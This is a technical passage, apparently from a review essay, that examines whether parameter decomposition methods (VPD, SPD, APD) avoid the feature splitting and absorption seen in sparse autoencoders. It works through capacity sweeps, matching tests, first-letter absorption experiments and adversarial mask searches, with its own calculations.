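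In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the ablation test keeps components from splitting indefinitely. They consider a mechanism that works in a two-dimensional space and therefore needs two subcomponents. A decomposition could lower its minimality penalty by replacing these two with many narrow subcomponents and marking only one as important at a time, like the parts spaced around a circle in the earlier example. But the masks would leave many of the others partly switched on, which would make the output too large and turn it in the wrong direction.

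The lookup table described earlier is the extreme case of this splitting, and it fails for the same reason. Its entries also cannot be combined into an explanation that covers several examples. Angsten, in an Alignment Forum post about VPD, calls the ability to combine explanations a core aspiration of the method.

The argument rests on a real difference from SAEs. An inactive SAE latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the loss doesn't depend on what it would have added. In SPD and VPD, the loss still penalizes an unimportant subcomponent if including it changes the output. How strongly this discourages splitting depends on how much the extra subcomponents disrupt the output and how much they otherwise improve the decomposition.

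### What a copy costs

A simple calculation, not taken from any of the papers, shows the size of the damage. Suppose a network has one mechanism that adds w to the output and uses it in n different contexts. The decomposition makes n full-strength copies and marks one as important in each context. The copies add up to nw, so to match the original weights, the decomposition adds another component of strength −(n − 1)w, which it always marks as unimportant.

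In any one context, the important copy has a mask of 1. The other n − 1 copies have masks m₂, m₃, … mₙ, and the cancelling part has a mask r, all drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The error in the output is

w(m₂ + m₃ + … + mₙ) − (n − 1)w · r

Each mask averages ½, so the two terms cancel on average. A uniform mask has a variance of 1/12, however, and independent variances add. The copies contribute (n − 1)w²/12 and the cancelling part contributes (n − 1)²w²/12, which makes the expected squared error

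w² · n(n − 1)/12

The worst masks switch on every copy and remove the cancelling part, or do the opposite. Either choice changes the output by (n − 1)w, so the squared error is w²(n − 1)².

| Number of copies | Expected squared error, random masks | Squared error, worst masks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.17w² | w² |
| 3 | 0.5w² | 4w² |
| 4 | w² | 9w² |
| 10 | 7.5w² | 81w² |

With four copies, the typical error under random masks is already as large as the mechanism's own effect. The adversary increases the penalty sixfold for two copies and nearly twelvefold for many. It can find this flaw without adapting to single inputs, because the same mask setting harms all n contexts. VPD's limits on the adversary, which stop it from exploiting chance noise, would therefore not protect the copies.

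Splitting a general component into n copies does little to reduce the decomposition's loss. The general component adds 1 to the minimality penalty whenever the network needs the mechanism, and so does a single active copy. Splitting therefore doesn't reduce that penalty, although VPD's frequency penalty does favour several rarely needed components over one that many inputs need. An SAE has no comparable penalty for splitting, because its loss is never computed with the inactive latents switched on.

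The two-dimensional example from the VPD paper offers a larger reward for splitting, because one narrow subcomponent replaces two general ones. A mechanism that multiplies every vector in a plane by w can be replaced with n narrow parts whose directions are spaced evenly over a half-circle, plus parts that cancel the surplus. If every input lies along one of the n directions, the same method gives an expected squared error of w² · n(n − 2)/48 under random masks. With four directions, the error is w²/6, and each input needs one subcomponent instead of two.

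Whether that trade lowers the total loss depends on w and on the loss coefficients. In the main VPD run, each fully important subcomponent adds 0.0002 to the loss at every token where the network needs it, before the frequency penalty. The two reconstruction losses each have a coefficient of 0.5, so removing one important subcomponent lowers the total loss only if those two losses together rise by less than about 0.0004 on those tokens. Splitting a mechanism with a strong effect on the output would almost certainly raise them by more than this. Splitting a weak mechanism might not, because the rise in reconstruction loss shrinks with the square of w while the reduction in the minimality penalty stays the same. A stronger minimality penalty would also favor splitting. The objective discourages this sort of splitting, but it would be surprising if every mechanism in a language model had a large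 enough effect to prevent it.

A subcomponent can also split without penalty. Suppose a network treats commas and question marks alike, and they lie along perpendicular directions v₁ and v₂. A single subcomponent u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ handles both marks. The decomposition could instead use two subcomponents, uv₁ᵀ and uv₂ᵀ, which sum to exactly the same matrix and leave no surplus to cancel. On a comma, the second subcomponent's activation is zero, so its mask makes no difference. This split passes the ablation test under any masks, random or adversarial. It also leaves the minimality penalty unchanged, since each mark needs one subcomponent either way.

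The VPD paper's heading that VPD does not suffer from feature splitting is therefore too strong as a statement of principle. The ablation test discourages narrow parts that overlap and have to be cancelled, but it does not discourage parts that read from separate directions, even if the network does the same thing with all of them. This second kind of splitting is limited because a matrix that reads from 768 dimensions has room for at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and beyond that the parts begin to interfere. A decomposition could split in this way and then stop, even with capacity left.

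### The capacity sweep

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the claim by using VPD to decompose the same four-layer language model at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the size of the main decomposition. The four runs had about 19,500, 38,900, 77,800 and 155,600 subcomponents available, and the second was the main run itself.

The number of alive subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in every run. The smallest run used about a third of its capacity, and the largest used about 4 percent. The number of subcomponents needed per token and the quality of the reconstruction also stayed about the same, so the larger runs did not keep the total down by using more subcomponents per token or reconstructing less accurately.

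For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders and separate transcoders for each MLP layer on the same model, with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents. Both types used nearly all their latents at both sizes, so the dictionary that was eight times larger had nearly eight times as many latents in use.

The sweep's 6,500 to 7,000 alive subcomponents can't be compared directly with the main run's 9,972, because the two counts use different thresholds. The main run's count includes every subcomponent whose average causal importance is above one in a million, so it depends on how large the importances are as well as how often they occur. The sweep's count includes subcomponents that activate at least once per million tokens, which depends on how large an importance must be to count as an activation.

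A component's importance cannot exceed 1, so its average can be above one in a million only if it is above zero on more than one token in a million. If every value above zero counted as an activation, the sweep's count on the same text should therefore be at least 9,972. The count is lower, so the sweep probably excluded very small importances or used a smaller sample of text.

Bushnaq and colleagues recommend using average importance rather than counting activations, because subcomponents often have tiny, meaningless activations that make it hard to choose a cut-off. The absolute number of 6,500 to 7,000 therefore deserves little weight. The trend is more reliable, because applying the same threshold to all four runs should not by itself produce a flat line.

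The sweep is good evidence against open-ended splitting, since almost 150,000 subcomponents went unused when VPD was given four times the normal number. The count of alive subcomponents could still miss very narrow splitting, because it excludes any that activate less than once per million tokens. A pure lookup table, in which each component serves one training example, would have almost no alive components by this measure. But if general subcomponents were breaking up into such rare pieces as capacity grew, the count should have fallen, and it did not.

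The flat count is much weaker evidence about whether the subcomponents were already split at the smallest size. The base64 example came from comparing a dictionary that was too small with one that had more room. Even VPD's half-size run had nearly three times as many subcomponents as the sweep counted as alive, so a lack of capacity mostly wasn't forcing VPD to combine distinct things in one subcomponent. Some matrices may have been closer to their limits. In the main run, the first layer had 3,709 alive subcomponents by the more inclusive count, and the half-size run allowed that layer 4,864. If VPD had given a separate subcomponent to every punctuation mark that has its own direction, it could have done so in all four runs, and the count would have stayed flat.

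A useful extension would start well below 6,500 subcomponents and increase the capacity from there. If VPD splits subcomponents, a general one found at the smaller sizes would give way to several narrower ones before the count levels off. The experiment would show whether this happens, but not which level of detail the network itself uses.

### Matching components across sizes

The additional latents that appear as the transcoders' count grows could be new or could be pieces of old ones. Leask and colleagues designed their stitching experiment to distinguish these cases, while Bushnaq and colleagues used a geometric test. For each alive unit in one decomposition, they looked for units in another whose output vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with its own. If a unit from a small decomposition had more than one match in a large one, they took this as evidence that the larger one had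 split it.

In the 4,000-latent per-layer transcoder, 57.0 percent of latents had more than one match in the 32,000-latent version. For VPD, 2.7 percent of components in the half-size run had more than one match in the run at four times the normal size. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the pattern was qualitatively stable for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7.

The 57 percent supports their explanation of the transcoders' growth. The 2.7 percent is much harder to interpret, because even VPD runs that differ only in their random seed do not resemble one another closely. The average cosine similarity between an output vector and its best match in the other run is 0.48, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoders with their usual training loss. If the best match is usually below 0.5, few subcomponents will have even one match, and fewer will have two.

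Suppose a subcomponent in the small run becomes two in the large run, and both write in the same direction. If the difference between runs also rotates that direction to a cosine similarity of 0.48 with the original, the test finds no matches and counts the subcomponent as unsplit. It would give the same result if the subcomponent had stayed whole. A low score can therefore mean either that VPD's subcomponents do not split or that its runs are too different for this test to detect splitting.

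The results are stable down to a threshold of 0.3, which is some evidence against widespread splitting. Many more VPD subcomponents should have at least one match at that level, so splitting should be easier to see. A better measure would be the proportion of matched subcomponents that have multiple matches. It would also help to compare two runs of the same size, where extra capacity cannot explain multiple matches. The rate of multiple matches between those runs would be the baseline for judging the 2.7 percent.

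The transcoders in the matching test were trained to reconstruct each layer's activations, whereas VPD was trained to preserve the model's final output. Transcoders trained on the final output would make a fairer comparison. They are about as inconsistent across seeds as VPD, with an average best match of 0.44 for per-layer transcoders of this kind. If they also had few multiple matches while still using most of a larger dictionary, that would show the test measures consistency between runs more than splitting.

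For VPD, the test also covers only the output vectors of the matrices that lead out of the MLP neurons, not the attention matrices or the matrices that lead into the neurons. Even among those vectors, the threshold can miss a split into several parts. If an output vector is the sum of n perpendicular vectors of equal length, its cosine similarity with each of them is 1/√n. That is 0.71 for two parts and 0.58 for three, but exactly 0.5 for four, which is too low to count as a match. The same is true for transcoders, so their 57 percent may be an underestimate.

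The flat count of alive subcomponents is thus better evidence for VPD than the matching test. If the count stays the same as capacity grows eightfold, any large-scale splitting would have to come with almost as much merging or disappearance elsewhere. That is possible, but nothing in the method suggests that the two should balance at every size.

### Whether the ablation test is the cause

All four runs in the sweep used the ablation test, so the sweep does not show that the test kept the count flat. The count could have stayed flat partly because training settled on a set of useful subcomponents early on and then failed to bring the unused ones back, even if a finer decomposition would have had a lower loss. The random masks give unused subcomponents a training signal, which makes this less likely than in APD but does not guarantee that training finds the better solution.

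Two experiments could help separate these explanations. The first would repeat the sweep with the unimportant subcomponents always fully removed. Bushnaq and colleagues' argument implies that the number of alive subcomponents should then grow with capacity. The second would replace some subcomponents of a finished decomposition with copies and a cancelling part, then continue training. If the ablation test works as they argue, training should merge the copies again, at least for mechanisms with a strong effect on the output.

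Bushnaq and colleagues say they have seen the same qualitative result in every model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD, despite extensive searches over the settings. Those models include several toy models with known mechanisms and a language model, smaller than the main one, trained on a dataset of short, simple stories called SimpleStories. The SPD runs suggest that random masks may be enough to stop the number of components from growing indefinitely, even without an adversary. But Bushnaq and colleagues present component counts at different capacities for only one language model, with one run at each size, and no group outside the developers appears to have published a replication of the sweep.

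## Whether specific components absorb general ones

A flat component count is little evidence about absorption, because a specific component can take over some of the cases a general one handled without changing the total. Absorption also misleads readers in a way that ordinary splitting does not. If a latent for words starting with L splits into one for capital L and one for lowercase l, both are still easy to recognise. An absorbed latent seems to track a simple property but fails to activate on a few cases for no obvious reason.

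### The first-letter experiments

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how SAEs represent the first letter of a word, and named the problem absorption. They worked mainly with the language model Gemma 2 2B and with SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection. They gave the model a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then asked it for the first letter of a new word. The task suits the study because the right answer is known for every word.

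A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for a property along one direction in the activations. One probe was trained for each letter and matched to the SAE latent most similar to it. None of the SAEs identified first letters as well as the probes did.

Latent 6510 in layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 means it activates on every S word and nothing else. But it did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. Latent 1085 activated on variants of "short" instead.

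Latent 1085 carried the missing information. Its direction aligned with the "starts with S" probe only about a fifth as well as latent 6510's did, but latent 1085 activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe direction. Removing latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other latent. Removing it no longer had a significant effect once Chanin and colleagues had deleted the part of its direction that lay along the probe.

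The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classified correctly. A correctly classified word counts as absorbed if none of the main latents for its letter activated, and one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer and pointed at least slightly along the probe direction.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token. They think their measure underestimates absorption, since it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed information or where the main latent activates only weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved information about the first letter away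 from the word's own position.

### Why sparsity causes absorption

The sparsity penalty can cause absorption when a specific feature ("short") never occurs without a more general one ("starts with S"). An SAE with a separate latent for each feature must activate both on the word "short". If the "short" latent writes both features' directions, the "starts with S" latent can stay off, which gives an equally good reconstruction with a smaller sparsity penalty.

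Chanin and colleagues prove this for perpendicular directions f₁ (general) and f₂ (specific). A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| Latent | Direction it reads | Direction it writes |
|---|---|---|
| General | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Specific | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

When both features are present with strength 1, the general latent activates at 1 − δ and the specific one at 1. The output is (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁, which equals f₁ + f₂ for every δ. The total activation is 2 − δ, so the sparsity penalty is lowest at δ = 1, where the general latent is off.

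An SAE with four latents, trained on artificial data with four features, recovered all four when the features occurred independently. One feature was present on 25 percent of inputs and the others on 5 percent each. When one of the rarer features could occur only with the common one, absorption appeared between those two, while the other two latents were unaffected. An SAE that limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their strength showed the same pattern, but it could use an average of only two latents per input, while the inputs had an average of 2.14 features.

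The post *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* also describes less regular hierarchies. When the general feature varied in strength, with a standard deviation of 0.1, its latent still activated on inputs containing both features, but only at about 0.2. This partial absorption lets the SAE correct for differences in strength. In another run, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 percent of the time. The general latent then activated at 0.61 on inputs containing both features when the sparsity penalty was low, and did not activate at all when the penalty was four times as high.

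Absorption requires the general latent to read from one direction and write to another. Forcing the two directions to match removed absorption in the toy models, but reconstruction was no longer perfect when the features were in superposition. The post does not test this remedy on a language model.

### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-known remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size inside one autoencoder. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activations by itself. If the smallest one has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", the general latent has to cover "short" as well.

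*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* cites results from SAEBench, a set of standard SAE tests, in which Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B had substantially less absorption than other designs. Some absorption remains in a weaker form, however. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports that a strongly active specific latent still tends to reduce the activation of the general one, even when both are on. Because SAE design can reduce absorption, a fair comparison with parameter decomposition should include Matryoshka SAEs.

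### The same saving for weights

Parameter decomposition also penalizes each component an input needs, so absorbing a general component into specific ones could reduce the penalty. But its components have to add up to the original weights, which makes it harder to copy a mechanism. The calculations below are not taken from any paper and use deliberately simple cases.

Suppose mechanism A runs on every input, while mechanism B runs on a fraction q of them. The obvious decomposition has one component for each and needs both wherever B runs. An absorbing decomposition replaces B with A + B. The total now contains A twice, so a third component, −A, corrects it:

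| Inputs | Important | Unimportant |
|---|---|---|
| B does not run | A | A + B, −A |
| B runs | A + B | A, −A |

Every input now needs only one component. Removing both unimportant components at once leaves the output exactly right.

The ablation test detects the extra copy of A by masking the copies separately. If a is the size of A's effect on the output, the expected squared error under random masks is a²/6 on every input, as in the earlier calculation for two copies.

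Now let λ be the penalty for one important component and c the weight on the squared error. Absorption saves λ on a fraction q of inputs and costs ca²/6 on all of them. It therefore lowers the loss when

a² < 6qλ/c

With c = 1, λ = 0.01 and q = 0.25, this means an effect smaller than about 0.12. As with splitting, weak mechanisms are the most vulnerable to absorption.

Adversarial masks raise the squared error to a², which lowers the largest a² at which absorption is worthwhile. If random and adversarial masks have equal weight, this limit is 3.5 times smaller.

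VPD's frequency penalty has the opposite effect, because it penalizes general components heavily. In the main VPD run, a component needed at all 32,768 positions in a batch adds 0.0002 per position through the minimality penalty and about 0.0015 through the frequency penalty. If specific components replaced it at a tenth of the positions, the two penalties together would fall by about 0.00018, roughly nine times the reduction from the minimality penalty alone.

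A similar trade-off occurs in SAEs. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use "absorption" for almost the reverse case, in which a general direction replaces several specific ones. If k specific features are active and each differs from the general direction by α, using the general direction alone gives a lower total loss once the penalty per latent reaches α²k/(k − 1). As with weights, the result depends on the size of the penalty relative to the square of the lost effect.

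Training can also lower the loss by marking a very weak mechanism as unimportant everywhere. Under random masks, this adds ca²/3 to the loss on every input and subtracts λ. If B runs on fewer than half the inputs, this always lowers the loss more than absorption does whenever absorption would lower it at all. In that case, a very weak general mechanism is more likely to be missing from the explanation than to be absorbed into a specific component.

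### Rank and attribution as obstacles

SPD and VPD restrict absorption further, because a rank-one subcomponent can hold two mechanisms only if they read along the same direction or write along the same direction. A mechanism that reads "starts with S" and one that reads "short" usually write different information, so a single subcomponent could not hold both.

If a general component A and a specific component B share a direction, a single component A + B could be important on every input. This is simpler than absorption because it needs no copy of A and no −A to correct for it. Each input would still need only one component, and the masks would cause no error. An SAE latent cannot do this because it always writes the same direction, whereas a weight component responds to its input and includes B's contribution only when B is relevant. Sharing a direction is therefore more likely to produce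 one component that does both jobs than a general component that is inactive on some inputs where it applies.

APD allows components of any rank, so this restriction does not apply, but its attribution ranking is an obstacle. On inputs where B does not run, A, A + B and −A all change the output by the same magnitude, so they have equal attributions. If APD keeps one of them, it may keep −A, which produces the opposite of the right output. If it keeps two, their combined effect is either twice A's or zero.

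Training could keep the correction from being selected by splitting it into two components of −A/2, each with half the attribution. But because APD selects components by ranking their attributions, it still could not leave A out on exactly the inputs where A + B is selected. Suppose B runs on 20 inputs in a batch of 100, and APD selects one component per input on average, or 100 in total. If A and B have perpendicular effects of equal size, A + B has the highest attribution on those 20 inputs and takes 20 of the 100 places. A should take the other 80, on the inputs where B does not run. However, A's attribution is just as high on the 20 inputs that already have A + B, where selecting it would count A twice.

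APD also presets the average number of components used per input. If that average is 1.2, the ordinary decomposition into A and B would fit perfectly, and using fewer components would bring no benefit. Absorption would help mainly if the average were set too low. These obstacles would make absorption rare in all three methods if it always required a −A component.

### Absorption without a correction

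The sparse autoencoder solution that Chanin and colleagues describe has an exact counterpart in weights, in which the general component reads the general property minus the specific one.

Take writing directions u_A and u_B and perpendicular reading directions v_A and v_B of length 1, and suppose that the specific property never occurs without the general one. The original matrix is

W = u_A v_Aᵀ + u_B v_Bᵀ

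Two other rank-one components have exactly the same sum:

W = u_A(v_A − v_B)ᵀ + (u_A + u_B)v_Bᵀ

If each property has strength 1 whenever it is present, the components produce these outputs:

| Component | General property only | Both properties |
|---|---|---|
| u_A(v_A − v_B)ᵀ | u_A | 0 |
| (u_A + u_B)v_Bᵀ | 0 | u_A + u_B |

Each input needs only one component. The other contributes nothing, so masking it has no effect, as in the earlier split between commas and question marks. Unlike that split, this one also lowers the minimality penalty, because the ordinary decomposition needs two components whenever both properties are present.

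The other obstacles don't prevent this either. Both components have rank one, and SPD's small importance networks can easily assign the general component an importance of 0 when its activation is 0. In the batch of 100 inputs, APD also gives the 100 places to the right components, because the general component has no attribution on the 20 inputs where the specific one replaces it.

The argument depends on the two properties having matching strengths. If the general property varies around the specific one with a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the toy SAE, the general component still has a small activation on joint inputs, and random masks cause an expected squared error of a²/300. With c = 1 and λ = 0.01, treating the component as unimportant on those inputs lowers the loss for effects up to about 1.7, compared with 0.12 in the earlier example with −A. Even fairly strong mechanisms could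 therefore be vulnerable to absorption if the two strengths match closely enough. Where the strengths differ more, the general component would have to remain partly or fully important.

The fix from the toy SAEs, making each latent read and write the same direction, does not carry over easily to parameter decomposition. It works for SAEs because they reconstruct their own input. A weight matrix usually turns one kind of information into another, so its components have to read and write different directions.

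A reader who labels the first component "starts with S" would wrongly expect the network to need it on "short", and deleting that component to remove the behaviour would leave "short" unaffected. This may not matter if the aim is only to account for the output on each input, since the absorbing decomposition is perfectly faithful and even shorter. If absorption counts as a kind of splitting, this example also contradicts the claim that VPD avoids splitting in principle.

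### How to test for it

No one appears to have published an absorption test on a parameter decomposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the mechanistic interpretation of these decompositions as still under evaluation.

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report that the main run produced two subcomponents in the second layer that help attention heads find the previous token. They are active on 96.7 and 99.8 percent of tokens, so specific components have absorbed little of this general function, despite the frequency penalty. Nobody appears to have checked whether a specific component performs it on the remaining tokens.

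The same layer has one subcomponent that activates on words that predict a form of "to be", such as "there" and "it", and another that activates only on "it". With complete absorption, the first would stop activating on "it". Both activate on "it", which counts against absorption in this case, but this is only one pair, and the developers chose to study it for another reason.

A direct test could use a small network whose matrix is the W above, with the feature frequencies from the toy SAE. SPD and VPD would each decompose it twice, once with independent features and once with the specific feature appearing only in inputs that contain the general one. The general component's reading direction has a cosine similarity of 0 with v_B in an ordinary decomposition, and full absorption would change this to about −0.71. Repeating the experiment with different penalties and more variable strengths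 would test whether the calculation predicts when absorption begins.

Chanin and colleagues' procedure would need some changes for a language model. An experimenter would train a probe for a general property, find the subcomponents that usually handle it, and collect inputs on which the probe succeeds but those subcomponents have an importance near 0. Answering the prompts correctly must require the property, as it does with the first-letter prompts. Otherwise, a low importance may only mean that the model did not need the property on that input. The four-layer model may be too small to spell, so the test might have to use grammar instead, such as whether a noun is singular or plural.

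The experimenter would next look for a specific subcomponent that supplies the missing information. If absorption has occurred, removing only the general mechanism's writing direction from that subcomponent should damage the answer. The experimenter could then repeat the decomposition with a higher minimality penalty. If the penalty causes absorption as it does in SAEs, the number of such cases should rise.

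## How far trained decompositions pass the ablation test

No trained decomposition passes the ablation test exactly. The size of the remaining error matters because the arguments against splitting and absorption rely on copied mechanisms causing errors under the test. If training leaves errors that large uncorrected, the copies can remain.

### Predictions with parts removed

Bushnaq and colleagues checked the main VPD run on held-out text using the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The original model's loss is 2.71, which corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of 6.7 percent. They left out the delta components and set the masks in several ways. The probabilities in this table follow from their losses:

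| Masks | Loss | Typical probability | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 6.7% | 100% |
| Every subcomponent kept whole | 2.72 | 6.6% | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 5.8% | 26.9% |
| Only importances above 0, kept whole | 2.94 | 5.3% | 11.8% |
| Only importances above 0.1, kept whole | 2.95 | 5.2% | 11.3% |
| Each mask equal to the importance | 2.99 | 5.0% | 9.4% |
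| Only importances above 0.5, kept whole | 3.02 | 4.9% | 8.0% |

The last column converts the loss into a share of the original model's training. Random masks recover 26.9 percent because the original model had the same loss 26.9 percent of the way through its 100,000 training steps. Late in training, the loss falls very slowly, so an increase of only 0.01 already lowers the share by 18 percentage points. The measure may also overstate the share recovered, because the original run lowered its learning rate gradually over all 100,000 steps, and a shorter run with its own schedule would probably have reached a loss of 2.84 sooner.

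The only other figure that Bushnaq and colleagues know of comes from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents, which recovered 10 percent when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD recovers between 8 and 27 percent while replacing 24 matrices at once. That looks favourable, but the comparison assumes that both original models used their training compute about equally well, and the model VPD decomposes is far smaller than GPT-4.

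The decomposition fails the test, which requires every mask that keeps the important subcomponents whole to give the same loss. The loss rises as the masks remove more of the unimportant ones. It is 2.72 when they are all present, 2.84 when random masks leave about half of their total strength, and 2.94 when they are all removed. Together, subcomponents with an importance of 0 therefore lower the loss by 0.22, even if no single one makes much difference.

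The remaining error is large enough to allow for many weak copies. At the end of training, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.24 under random masks and 0.57 under the training adversary's masks. By the earlier estimate, dropping an important subcomponent improves VPD's training objective if it raises these two losses by less than about 0.0004 combined. Their total is roughly 2,000 times that. Much of it may be ordinary imprecision, but it could also include many small copies or absorbed mechanisms that added less to the training loss than correcting them would have.

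### Searching for the worst masks

In a harder test, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging masks on a batch of 128 passages of 512 tokens each. Each subcomponent kept the same mask setting across the whole batch.

| Search steps | Divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A uniform guess over the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would give a divergence of at most ln 50,277, or about 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model does much worse than this because it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens. In the web version of the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues add that setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67.2.

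The paper describes the decomposition as somewhat robust to about 20 steps and "clearly not at all robust" to 160 or more. After 20 steps, the masked model's text still makes some sense. The paper lists this weakness as a limitation of the method and suggests that better search methods could make future decompositions substantially more robust.

The divergence after 20 steps is probably the most relevant to splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues generally take smaller steps when they take more of them, so a longer search mainly adjusts the masks more finely. Exposing a strong copy doesn't require fine adjustment, because the search only has to keep the copy and remove the part that cancels it. If the decomposition had many strong copies, the divergence should already be large after 20 steps. The much higher values in longer searches could come from many weak copies, or from small effects that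 the search combines through several layers.

Chance effects on single inputs also can't easily explain the later values. The search adjusted about 39,000 settings, one for each subcomponent and delta component, on a batch of 65,536 token positions. An average divergence of 40 across those positions suggests that the same masks cause damage on many inputs. An experimenter could check this by finding masks on one batch and applying them to fresh text. If the damage carried over, the decomposition would have the kind of systematic flaw that the adversary is meant to expose.

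### Training without an adversary

To see what the adversary contributes, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a control with the same settings but no adversarial loss. The adversarial version did much better, especially when they set r close to 0, so that the masks removed nearly all of each unimportant subcomponent.

Random masks hardly ever remove nearly all of the unimportant material at once, because the average r across 38,912 subcomponents is always very close to one half. A decomposition trained only on random masks can therefore work well when about half of that material is present and badly when nearly all of it is gone.

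It also has a cheaper way to hide copies. The earlier calculation for n copies of a mechanism of strength w used a single part to cancel the surplus, and most of the error came from the random mask on that part. Suppose that the decomposition spreads the cancellation over many spare subcomponents instead. Their random masks average out, and the expected squared error falls from w²n(n − 1)/12 towards w²(n − 1)/12:

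| Copies | Random masks, one cancelling part | Random masks, cancellation spread out | Worst masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17w² | 0.08w² | w² |
| 4 | w² | 0.25w² | 9w² |
| 10 | 7.5w² | 0.75w² | 81w² |

Spreading the cancellation across small pieces does not help against an adversary, which can remove them all together. Under random masks alone, however, extra capacity lowers the penalty for splitting by providing more spare subcomponents. Spreading the cancellation also lowers the penalty for absorption from a²/6 to a²/12 in the case that needs a −A component.

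Bushnaq and colleagues report that random masks are enough in many toy settings but caused several problems in language models. Without an adversary in training, a later search could find masks with "worse-than-random reconstruction loss". The main VPD run, which was trained with an adversary, also becomes worse than a uniform guess if the search is long enough, so adversarial training improves robustness but does not guarantee it.

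This weakens the evidence from SPD more than the evidence from VPD. According to the VPD paper, no earlier application of SPD had measured how well the output is preserved under adversarial masks. A flat number of components in an SPD run is still a real observation, but it can't be attributed to the components passing the ablation test. The missing test matters more in language models, where researchers usually can't compare the components directly with known mechanisms as they can in toy models.

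Christensen and Smith, for example, trained SPD with random masks and with each mask set equal to the importance. In their toy transformer, masks equal to the importance changed the output by only about 0.0001, but the attention pattern in the first layer diverged from the original by 0.385. Some of that difference may be harmless, because the task depends on attention at only a few positions. Still, it shows that an almost perfect output does not guarantee the same internal computation.

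They also noticed that when a decomposition covers only a few examples, training can use the idle components to build a new, smaller circuit. To prevent this in GPT-2 small, which they decomposed using two sentences, they masked only some of the layers at a time. Their best evidence there comes from a test without masks, in which they removed the directions they had found from the original weights. This made the model less likely to complete the sentence about one athlete's sport but had little effect on the other sentence. The result supports the particular directions they tested, but it is weak evidence about whether all the idle components are harmless.

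### Noise from idle circuits

Bushnaq and colleagues do not want a decomposition to withstand every possible mask, because an adversary can choose a mask that makes the small amounts of noise from idle circuits in superposition add up. How much this increases the total noise depends on the number of idle circuits.

Suppose that n idle circuits each move the output by ε, up or down at random. Normally their effects add up to about ε√n, but an adversary can raise this to about εn/2. In the main VPD run, about 9,770 of the subcomponents that are alive overall are unnecessary at a typical token. If each added the same amount of independent noise, an adversary could make the total about 50 times as large. This factor grows with √n, so it would be ten times larger in a network with a hundred times as many idle circuits, even if the decomposition were just as accurate.

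There is some evidence of such noise in a real but very small language model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They used a transcoder for its MLP and calculated about 331 million "virtual weights", the direct connections between tokens, positions, latents and predictions. Many of these connections had little effect on the predictions, and some made them worse. For instance, the largest positive connection from the token "IN" to the predictions favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

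Turner, Wu and Batson estimated how far removing each connection would move the predicted probabilities. Removing the 70 percent with the smallest effects raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by about 0.07. This supports the idea that a trained network contains many connections that barely affect its predictions. It doesn't show how much damage an adversary could do by removing only the weak connections that push the predictions one way, because removing all the weak connections together lets opposite effects cancel.

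The same results make it harder to say which circuits are idle. The estimated effects spanned about ten orders of magnitude, with no gap between effective and ineffective connections. In a smaller sample, nearly half of the connections helped at least slightly on average. These connections are products of several matrices, so removing one is not the same as removing a VPD subcomponent. But Turner, Wu and Batson expect similar interference between the components of APD and VPD. If the effects of those components also vary continuously, any cutoff between important and unimportant ones is partly a matter of choice.

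Bushnaq and colleagues accept that idle circuits are somewhat involved in the output, and that an explanation that leaves them out is therefore only mostly faithful. They usually consider the shorter description worth the loss in faithfulness.

### When robustness becomes a choice

Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is necessary. They suggest considering the ablations someone would realistically perform when studying or editing the model, and the inputs that person cares about. A decomposition would be good enough if those ablations were unlikely to expose its weaknesses.

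This is sensible for a specific task, but it changes what the ablation test can establish. Two researchers with the same decomposition could disagree on whether a subcomponent may count as unimportant on an input, because the answer depends on what they plan to do. The strict version would require them to agree. Leask and colleagues similarly recommended choosing an SAE's dictionary size to suit the task. VPD may still need fewer such choices, since its component count barely changed with capacity, but its developers can't use a fixed standard of robustness to rule out splitting in general.

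A looser standard also gives less assurance that explanations of single inputs will combine. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether their decomposition is robust enough to build an explanation of the whole model from them. They could test this by combining the important components of two inputs, then ten, then a thousand, and measuring how much the predictions change. People would actually use these masks, so the result would be easier to interpret than the damage after 320 steps of an artificial search.

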